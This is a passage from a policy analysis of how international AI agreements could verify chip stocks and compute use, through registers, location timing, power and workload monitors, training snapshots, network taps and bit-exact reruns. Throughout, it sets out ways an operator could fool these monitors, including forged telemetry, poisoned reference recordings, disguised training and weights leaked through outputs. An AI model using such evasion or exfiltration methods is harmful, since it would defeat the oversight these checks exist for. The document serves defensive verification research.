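Honest operators lose chips too. At the 0.45 per cent annual replacement rate from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 110 chips between one 90-day update and the next. If the operator discarded them without reporting it, 300 random checks just before the update would find a missing chip 28 per cent of the time. If newer chips under heavier use failed ten times as often, the fleet would lose about 1,100 in 90 days, and the checks would find a missing chip as often as if the operator had diverted 1,000.

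Repairs cause similar confusion. A broken chip may be at the manufacturer's workshop, and its replacement in the server has a different serial number. A verifier could allow for a certain number of missing chips, but the operator could then divert that many without being detected.

The draft's rule on broken chips is a better solution, because most chips that would otherwise be missing for innocent reasons would still be there to inspect. A dead chip stays on the register and the operator keeps it on a shelf, so an inspector can look at it if it is selected. This also makes the exact failure rate less important. However, a dead chip can't sign a random number, so inspectors would have to identify it by its markings or by examining its parts. Routine repairs would also be slower, because the imaginary operator, with about nine failures a week, would have to give 14 days' notice before sending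 any failed chip away, unless the technical body approved a standing arrangement.

### Seals, cameras and signal delays

A count shows that the chips were present on the day of the count. Cameras at the exits and seals on the racks help establish that they stayed there until the next count. Both are ordinary technology, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world. Scher and Thiergart think that cameras and guarded perimeters may be necessary if routine visits are too infrequent to catch an operator who moves chips between visits.

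An unbroken seal on a rack shows that nobody opened the rack after the inspector left, but not that the chips inside were genuine. Technicians also have to open racks to replace failed chips, so many seals will be broken for good reasons. Live video can replace some visits at lower cost, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could stage a video walkthrough or generate the video with AI.

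Chips can also help prove their own location. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has compared ways to do this. Satellite positioning can be accurate to about three metres, but according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, someone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment. IAPS prefers to time a chip's reply to a trusted server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

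An operator can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and gets held up, so a verifier who allows for these delays gets a more precise estimate. But an operator with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km, and that a system to enforce export controls would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system could often show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not that the imaginary operator had moved 1,000 chips to a warehouse across town. It also can't locate a chip that is switched off or in a crate, and Avellar and Grunewald mention shipping and warehousing as blind spots. But with a complete register, the verifier knows which chips should respond and can send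 inspectors to look for those that don't.

The method also depends on the private key staying secret. If an operator extracts the key, a device at the declared site can respond in place of a chip that is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a state with physical access to them, and expect more secure ones to take at least two years to develop. The record of similar technology supports their doubts. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's chip security features, according to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues. Signal delays are therefore a good way to decide where to send inspectors, but a poor substitute for inspections when the suspected cheat is a major power.

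### Chips outside the register

Sampling the register can reveal only the loss of registered chips. If one is missing, inspectors have its serial number, its last known location and an owner who has to account for it. They have none of these for a chip that nobody ever registered, and they could ask to see every chip in the register without learning that it exists.

If the unregistered chip is at a declared site, inspectors can find it by picking chips from the racks and looking them up in the register. Baker would combine this with a count of all the chips in each server room and a search of rooms that supposedly have none.

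Secret sites require other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several that a state can use without the suspect's permission, along with ways to evade them. Satellites can detect the heat from a data centre, but the operator could build it underground or pump the heat into a lake. Electricity records might reveal an unexplained load, unless the data centre is inside a power plant. Customs and financial records can expose large purchases of chips, though shell companies can disguise the buyer, and a state that makes its own chips doesn't have to import them. Whistleblowers could reveal almost anything, but a state could reduce that risk by keeping the staff small.

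It is uncertain how large a secret site has to be before anyone notices it. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. According to the draft agreement, written a year later, intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but detection is uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be quite difficult below 100. The imaginary operator's 1,000 chips would use only about 1.2 megawatts, so the verifier would probably have to find them through sales records or an informant.

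Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. Baker looked at the cases in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities, and found none in which its ordinary procedures had provided the lead. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. A chip verifier would have an advantage that the IAEA lacked, because all the most advanced chips come from a few factories, but that advantage applies fully only to chips made after monitoring starts.

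### A complete count and the question of use

The main objection to relying on the stock ledger is that even a perfect one does not record what the chips are doing. The imaginary operator could leave 14.4 minutes per chip per day unreported and still pass every count described above, with no seal broken and every chip responding from the correct location.

Scher and Thiergart accept this. They treat locating the chips as the first step and checking their use as the second. Governments can be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI only if they can account for nearly all the chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. The draft adds that the steps have to come in this order, because inspectors with current technology can't check the use of a chip they haven't found. Software that reports a chip's activity doesn't solve this problem, since an owner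 who wants to stay hidden can decline to install it.

This reply justifies starting with the count but not stopping there. The draft also requires continuous verification of chip use at every declared cluster, by methods that may include inspectors, power measurements and rerunning some of the declared work. If these methods prove inadequate, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

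This fallback is a strong argument for the stock ledger. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than working out what a running chip is computing, and a verifier who knows where the chips are can insist that they be switched off. Without a register, governments wouldn't know which chips to switch off. But switching off the imaginary fleet would lose 876 million chip-hours a year to prevent the misuse of 8.76 million, and the draft is meant to let people go on using existing AI models. As long as the chips are running, the verifier needs a way to account for their hours.

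## The case for accounting for chip-time: adding up declared work

The draft agreement bans training runs above a certain size, but it doesn't ban owning chips. An operator who wanted to break that rule could most easily use the chips in its own declared data centres, because it wouldn't have to smuggle hardware, build a secret site or fake a serial number.

Compute accounting makes the operator responsible for explaining how those chips' time was used. This is attractive because the verifier only has to establish that permitted work filled the time, without having to recognise a forbidden run.

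The share of chip-time that declared work must account for depends on how long a cheat might take over a hidden run. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours. The imaginary fleet of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a verifier who could explain a little over 90 per cent of them would know that nobody had completed such a run on the fleet that month. If the operator might spread the run over a year, the verifier has to explain more than 99 per cent of 876 million chip-hours.

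Counting the hours that chips were active is fairly easy. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Estimating how many hours the declared work should have taken is much harder, and they set out three ways to do it.

### Option A: assume efficient work

In option A, the verifier assumes that the operator ran its declared work about as efficiently as anyone could:

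chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

MFU (model FLOP utilisation) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model requires. The verifier subtracts the chip-hours calculated for the declared work from the active chip-hours, and the remainder is unexplained. The verifier uses high estimates of both peak speed and MFU so that an operator can't gain spare hours by working more efficiently than expected.

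MFU leaves out repeated operations, which keep a chip busy without adding to the declared total. In each training step, chips pass data forward through the network and then work backward to calculate how to adjust it. To save memory, they often repeat some or all of the forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so a step takes about three units of work without repetition and four if the chips repeat the whole forward pass. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all operations, including repeated ones, as a share of the chips' peak. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass and their HFU is 40 per cent, their MFU is only 30 per cent.

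A verifier could estimate the best achievable MFU from similar workloads on similar clusters, or by modelling the workload in detail. Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain either way.

### An error of five percentage points

Suppose an honest operator uses the imaginary fleet for a whole month of declared training, which takes 72 million chip-hours at an MFU of 40 per cent. The work is equivalent to 28.8 million chip-hours at peak speed. A verifier who assumes an MFU of 45 per cent divides 28.8 million by 0.45 and concludes that the work should have taken 64 million chip-hours. The other 8 million look unexplained, although the operator spent them on declared training.

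Suppose the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator secretly reaches 45. The operator finishes the same work in 64 million chip-hours and uses the other 8 million for something else, but the accounts still balance exactly because it reports that the work took all 72 million.

| Verifier assumes | Operator reaches | Hours explained | Hours the work took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | 64 million | 72 million | 8 million honest hours look suspicious |
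| 40% | 45% | 72 million | 64 million | 8 million diverted hours go unnoticed |

Eight million chip-hours equal about 11,000 chips running all month. At 45 per cent utilisation they yield roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so one month's error could hide a run above the 10^25 limit. A chip count can be exact to a single chip, which supplies 720 chip-hours in a month. To match that precision, the verifier would have to know the MFU to within about 0.0004 percentage points.

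Raising the assumed MFU helps the verifier catch cheats but makes more honest operators look guilty. The verifier can trade one error for the other, but needs a better estimate of MFU to reduce both.

### Declared and undeclared runs in the European Union

The European Union already has a rule that depends on such estimates. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk, and requires its provider to notify the European Commission. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) considered how to check compliance. They wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre as outside experts, so the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. They distinguish under-reporting the compute of a declared run from failing to declare a run at all.

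For declared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing several estimates of the same total. The company would calculate one from its hardware and another from the size of its model, and the regulator could add a third from the electricity used. This is easy to introduce, because the Act already lets the regulator ask for the information. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only if it were implausibly large, meaning more than tenfold. If the regulator's estimate were half the true figure, a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to fall below the threshold. A company could also invent a set of numbers that are consistent with each other.

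Cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours for billing, so they could provide independent figures. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and an AI developer and its cloud provider may belong to the same company. Also, multiplying the number of chips a customer uses by the hours available and an assumed utilisation gives only an upper bound on the size of a run.

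To find undeclared runs, the study mostly proposes identifying who has enough compute to train a large model. Cloud companies would identify their biggest customers, and regulators would map large clusters using public reports, chip sales and satellite images. Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from how well it performs. These methods might expose a company that had declared nothing. They would do much less to catch a company that declares one run and hides another on the same cluster, because the regulator already knows about both the company and the cluster.

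This may be good enough for the study, which aims to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. But a treaty verifier looking for 1 per cent of a fleet's time can't tolerate errors of a factor of 2.

### Option B: estimate operations from power

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might avoid guessing the utilisation by measuring electricity. In option B, it multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This gives the total number of hardware operations, including repeats. The verifier compares the total with

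hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The verifier would cap the ratio HFU ÷ MFU, which is the number of operations the chips perform for each one the model requires. If chips repeat the whole forward pass, the ratio is 4/3. But if the verifier allows 4/3, an operator that finds enough memory to avoid repetition could hide work equal to a third of the declared work. A cap of 1 would prevent this by banning repetition, but would make training substantially less efficient. Inference, the running of a finished model, normally involves no repetition, so option B suits it better than it suits training.

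The larger problem is that the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. They ran the same kind of calculation with five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. Energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, energy use varied by a factor of 2, mainly because some values, such as zeros, take less energy to multiply.

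An operator could therefore run its declared work on cheap data and spend the energy it saved on hidden work. The most it could hide, as a share β of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared format, is

β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's background power, and γ is the speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work. The first expression is the amount of hidden work that the spare energy could power, and the second is the amount that would fit in the remaining time.

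For declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in a faster 8-bit format, the energies were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, b was about 0.26, and γ was 2. In the worst case, h is 0.42 and β is 1.16, so the power readings can't rule out hidden work larger than everything the chip could have done in its declared format. This calculation assumes that the operator gets the best possible value of every quantity at once. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than a run with no hidden work.

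Rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware would lower β to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the clock speed of the operator's chips, which no deployable method can establish. Without that, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues reduce it to 0.059 by also assuming that the hidden work resembles one of two language-model calculations they measured, and that the chip stays warm and loaded. They don't extend the formula to many chips, but even if 5.9 per cent held across the imaginary fleet, it would be about six times what the operator wants to divert. The measurements also came from the A100's own energy counter, and an external meter would add its own errors.

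Knowing the energy cost of every type of work wouldn't be enough to rule out hidden work either. Baker and colleagues imagine one server that can do 100 operations of job X or 200 of job Y, and another that can do 200 of X or 100 of Y. The operator does 200 of Y on the first and 200 of X on the second, but claims to have done 100 of X on the first and 100 of Y on the second. The claim fits the power readings and leaves 200 operations hidden. They propose rejecting any account in which the operator assigned its jobs so inefficiently.

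### Option C: match each workload's signature

Different workloads make a chip's power rise and fall in different patterns. In option C, the verifier learns what pattern each declared workload should produce, and then

chip-hours explained = active chip-hours whose pattern matches verified declared work

The pattern could include data traffic as well as power. This avoids the need to know how much energy an operation uses, and makes covert work harder to hide, because it has to look like a particular declared job.

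Kimpson's experiment with a current probe on one H200 directly tests this idea. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of the chip while it was idle, reading prompts or generating text, and used no recordings of training. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive five-second windows looked unlike the recordings. The 188 hidden training episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and the typical delay before a new alarm was 3 seconds. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

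At that rate, the imaginary fleet would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, though, and the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during that half-hour, when the chip was generating text, but so short a test can't rule out a true rate of six an hour.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. Kimpson used one set to fit the model and another to set the alarm threshold. When he left idle time out of both, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. When he left it out of only the first set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose. Adding training to about 5 per cent of the threshold recordings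 completely concealed the hardest kind of hidden run.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made and spread them over several days, because with a reference from a single session the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. The verifier should also test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. His tests were still far from data-centre conditions, since he used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not designed to defeat his detector. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might squeeze a declared job into fewer hours without changing its pattern, which would bring back the spare hours from option A.

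### Telling training from other work

If an agreement restricted training but not inference, a verifier could use the same signals to classify work by type, without having to learn the signature of every declared job.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, which software can collect once a second without slowing the chip. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Their classifier correctly judged whether a run was training 98.2 per cent of the time, and it mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. If the imaginary fleet did nothing but inference for a month, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2.2 million chip-hours as training, three times what an operator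 would use by diverting 1 per cent of the fleet's chip-time.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. On disguises missing from its training data, it caught at least 90 per cent of cases for 15 of the 20 families, but between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest. The readings also come from software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this.

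An external probe avoids that assumption. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not encountered. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model.

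Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, leaving each one out of the classifier's training data in turn. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of them and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule that looks for the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they added the rule after seeing that disguise, so a new disguise might be harder to catch. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator would have to divert more hours to get the same result.

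Kimpson's tests suggest such a classifier may not transfer well to new workloads. He applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings. One caught the hidden training but also labelled all the honest prompt-reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed the hardest hidden run entirely. His equipment differed somewhat from theirs, which may partly explain these errors.

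A meter for a whole building would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated one. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same pace. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. One of eight hiding strategies worked, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs hidden this way over a full day. Small-scale tests suggested that an operator using this strategy would need roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same training result.

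In most of these simulations, the main training run accounted for 90 per cent of the peak AI power. The method could therefore be good at catching an operator who switches the whole fleet from inference to unreported training for 3.65 days, but the simulations provide little evidence about whether it would catch unreported training on 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

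These classifiers don't help much if the operator hides extra training behind declared training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who presents one large run as several unrelated smaller ones. The declared runs account for every hour of chip-time, and the classifier correctly labels all of it as training. To detect this, Petrie and colleagues propose that secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add up the computation.

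### Remedies for false alarms and their readiness

The simplest remedy under option A is to assume the best utilisation operators achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum. Companies have published some of the necessary data, but Baker and colleagues still list modelling optimal utilisation as an open research problem.

The verifier could also help an honest operator reach the assumed level of efficiency. AI companies probably have the expertise already, and the operator would save on electricity. A government might dislike giving technical help to a rival, but the rival's gain would be limited because many companies already reach about 50 per cent in training. Some operators are inefficient for good reasons, such as giving users faster answers, and engineering help would not remove those gaps.

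Under option B, the agreement could require operators to stay within the agreed ratio of hardware to model operations. Governments could write such a rule now, but enforcing it would require much better estimates of operations from power than Kimpson and colleagues obtained.

Combining options would also help, because an operator who exceeded the assumed utilisation might change the workload's power pattern, and option C could then catch what option A missed. The verifier could therefore assume a less extreme utilisation and accuse fewer honest operators. So far, the evidence for option C comes from single chips. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures as unfinished work.

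Whatever the method, the verifier can treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, as the IAEA does with anomalies in nuclear inspections. This practice is well established, but it works only if there are few enough alarms for inspectors to follow up.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated how ready the underlying tools are. Workload classification can be deployed now where operators cooperate, and so can coarse power monitoring. Classification that withstands deliberate evasion needs more engineering but no fundamental research. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested such classification against evasion, and studies published since have only begun to. Counting operations securely on the chip is further off. The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate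 of 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure version and another 4 years to deploy it widely.

Even with perfect sensors, all three options would rely on a separate check that the declared work really happened.

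## The case for accounting for chip-time: checking records of what ran

One way to check that declared work happened is to record evidence while the chips run, in a form the operator can't alter afterwards, and test a random sample of it later. The verifier can then test what the chips did, instead of estimating from their likely utilisation how long the work should have taken.

### Snapshots and training transcripts

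Shavit set out an early version of this idea in 2023. In his scheme, chips log traces of their work, operators keep records that explain the traces, and inspectors visit a random sample of chips to compare the two.

The traces are random snapshots of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip's firmware sends each snapshot to the operator's storage. It also either stores a hash of the snapshot in a place that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The operator can therefore keep its weights secret but can't swap them for others later.

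An inspector couldn't tell from a snapshot alone which model it came from, because large models don't fit on one chip and each snapshot contains only a piece of the model. The operator therefore has to keep a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Training is almost deterministic, so a true transcript should lead to the weights in the snapshot, and an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

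Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would take as much compute as the run itself. The verifier would instead pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the earlier one in each pair, and see whether the result comes close to the later one. Shavit didn't expect an exact match, because small hardware effects make repeated runs diverge. The repeats would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, so that the verifier never sees the operator's data.

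Shavit adapted this test from Proof-of-Learning, a method for showing who trained a model, and researchers have already found ways to fake those proofs. His version has to withstand a more capable cheater, who knows the true transcript and might use more computing power on a fake than on the original run. He suggested making operators commit to their data and settings before a run begins, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. Every run would also have to start from random weights that the verifier can check, to stop operators from splitting up long runs. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

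### How many chips to inspect

A large run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them with an incriminating snapshot. Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as

s = (log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)) × (M ÷ T)

where

q = (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

| Term | Meaning | Value in Shavit's example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Detection probability | 90% |
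| H | Size of the training run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips in the fleet | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| M | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

Dividing H by a gives the size of the run in chip-days. Dividing that by T gives the number of chips the run needs, and dividing again by C gives their share of the fleet. The expression with the exponential is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot in a monitoring period. So q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and has a snapshot showing that it did. The ratio of logarithms is the total number of inspections, calculated as for serial-number checks, and M ÷ T is the fraction of those inspections that falls in one period.

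In the example, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, equivalent to 314 chips, or 0.31 per cent of the fleet, working for a year. Each chip has a 95 per cent chance of taking a snapshot within 30 days, so q is about 0.30 per cent. Inspectors have to examine about 771 chips a year, or 63 every 30 days, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips. Shavit estimated that catching a run of this size anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. His figure of ten million chips may already be too low, given how many Nvidia alone has shipped.

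Shavit assumes that the cheat uses every chip at full speed. This is cautious, because at 40 per cent utilisation the run would need about 785 chips, and about 308 inspections a year would be enough. But the 90 per cent guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because a snapshot from the first 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't prove a violation, since the operator might have stopped there. A verifier who wants to catch smaller runs has to use a smaller H in the formula, and halving H roughly doubles the number of inspections.

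The formula also assumes that the hidden run stays on the same chips. Spreading it across more chips would make it easier to catch. If the imaginary operator takes 14.4 minutes a day from each of its 100,000 chips, about 1 per cent of all snapshots will show hidden work. Each chip takes about 36 snapshots a year, so around 31 per cent of the chips will have at least one snapshot that shows it. If inspectors can check every snapshot from the whole year, inspecting seven chips would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding one of these. If the operator uses 1,000 chips full-time instead, they need to inspect about 230. Snapshots would be a valuable complement to power-based accounting, which has the most trouble with small, scattered diversions.

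The snapshots would work only on chips that have the right firmware and that the verifier is allowed to monitor. Data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network. Until someone finds a way, he would exempt some chips from the snapshots.

### Recording the traffic

Many existing chips lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and a government may not trust features that a rival's companies designed. Researchers working on this in 2026 have mostly moved the recording from the chip to the network cables.

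Hidden work is of little use if its results can't get out, so Cankaya and colleagues would isolate a cluster and connect it to the outside only through cables with network taps, devices that copy and hash the passing traffic. If the operator later has to show that declared work produced the outgoing traffic, it can't send out a secretly trained model without risking discovery. The hashes don't prevent the operator from training the model.

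The operator and the verifier each need to be sure that the other isn't abusing the device. Cankaya and colleagues' design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. It sends the hashes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, so that the operator sees exactly what the verifier receives and can recompute it. Another component rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either.

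This works best for inference, because prompts and answers are small. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, mostly inside the data centre. To monitor training, the verifier would have to enclose the whole training cluster or tap much faster internal cables.

Data must also have no way out of the building except through the taps. Signals can leak by radio or through power lines, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring to prevent this.

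### One request, from capture to rerun

The most complete design is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026. It shows how a verifier could start from a hash and reach a judgement about what a chip did.

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. A tap on the cable to the servers copies the question, the answer and any unrelated traffic, without separating individual messages. It computes a hash for each group of packets and sends the hashes to both parties, who store them with their arrival times. From then on, the operator can't change the traffic it will have to explain. The operator keeps the original data and records which hashes belong to which jobs in a list called a manifest.

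Months later, the verifier picks one of those hashes at random and challenges the operator to explain it. The operator hands over the original data, the manifest entry and the server settings only to an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. Cankaya recommends at least three computer systems from different suppliers, so that the operator, the verifier and a third party can each trust one of them.

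These systems check that the data matches the hash, reassemble the question and the answer, and rerun the declared model on the question. An untrusted AI chip can do the heavy calculation, as long as it doesn't receive the answer the operator claimed, which it could copy. The systems then check whether the agreement permits the model and the way the customer used it. If they all find no problem, the verifier learns only that the hash passed.

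An operator that can't produce data matching the hash fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or its settings, but a technical fault could also be the cause, so someone has to investigate. Someone also has to investigate if the systems disagree with each other, and in that case they send no verdict out of the room.

### Unexplained information

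A rerun can give a slightly different answer even when the operator is honest. Chips round the result of each addition, so a total depends on the order in which they add the numbers, and a tiny difference can change which word a model picks next. A verifier who tolerates such differences gives the operator some freedom to choose its outputs, and the operator could use that freedom to smuggle out information.

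*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes putting a limit on this freedom. The verifier picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In information theory, the part of a token that a prediction leaves unexplained is

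unexplained bits = −log₂(probability that the permitted computation gave to the token)

A token that the computation predicts with certainty has no unexplained bits, and a token that it gives a 50 per cent chance has one unexplained bit. The total for all tokens is an upper limit on how much information from undeclared work could have left with them. The verifier can calculate this limit without knowing what the undeclared work was, or whether there was any.

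To protect its secrets, the operator could do the recomputation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or let the verifier do it inside one that the operator controls. The operator could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation produced a certain output and reveals nothing else about the computation.

Even a small unexplained remainder in each token adds up across a large cluster. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a thief could hide stolen weights in a model's answers. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token remain unexplained when a verifier accepts approximate reruns, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checks. At 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second,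 enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster runs at capacity and the operator controls every answer.

### Exact reruns

The leak would shrink to almost nothing if reruns matched exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary software. The runs matched to the last bit when he kept the chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips the same. The exceptions were some models in compressed integer formats, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

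The number of requests that a chip processes together, called the batch size, also affects the rounding. Unlike the other conditions, it changes constantly while a model is in use. But the operator can record it with just one extra number for each pass through the model, and so doesn't have to slow its chips down to make their work reproducible.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several kinds of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100, round their results. It reproduced a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, bit for bit.

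Exact reruns can expose unreported work through differences in rounding. An operator might understate its batch size to conceal extra work that the chips did alongside a declared request. A rerun at the declared batch size would then often fail to match the original result, because batch size can affect rounding. The check would miss some cases, since some batch sizes give identical results.

A successful rerun doesn't show that the agreement allowed the work. A verifier could in principle repeat a step of a forbidden training run and get a perfect match. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to tell allowed work from forbidden training without seeing the operator's secrets. Roughly, inference consists of many small, independent jobs, whereas the steps of a large training run build on one another. An operator could therefore prove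 that its work splits into small, independent jobs, which would rule out frontier training.

### What a machine has in memory

Traffic records cover what moved through the cables, but a hidden training run also has to store its weights between steps. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a machine for a random piece of the data that the operator claims it holds, and times the reply. Cankaya puts a read from a server's own memory at roughly 100 nanoseconds, and a fetch from another server at one to two microseconds. A slow reply would suggest that the data was somewhere else.

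The verifier can also use challenges to show that a machine has no memory left for anything else. It fills the memory with random numbers, which the operator can't compress, and then asks for some of them back. If the machine returns them all correctly and on time, any hidden data has almost certainly been overwritten. Frequent wipes would destroy the progress of a covert run.

Wipes take chip-time away from honest work, though. *Memory Wipes*, which reports the engineering firm Amodo Design's first experiments with Nvidia H200s, estimates that wiping a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would use 14 per cent of the available hours with disks and 0.4 per cent without them. The faster wipe is practical, but it leaves the disks as a place to hide data unless the verifier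 removes or isolates them.

### Sampling the records

A large operator handles far too many requests to rerun them all. The verifier can check a random sample instead, and its chance of finding a false record follows the same formula as for missing chips. Cankaya gives these results for checks that never miss a false record:

| Records checked | Chance of detecting a 1% false share | Chance of detecting a 0.1% false share | False share that a clean result rules out with 95% confidence |
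|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | Above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% | Above 0.03% |

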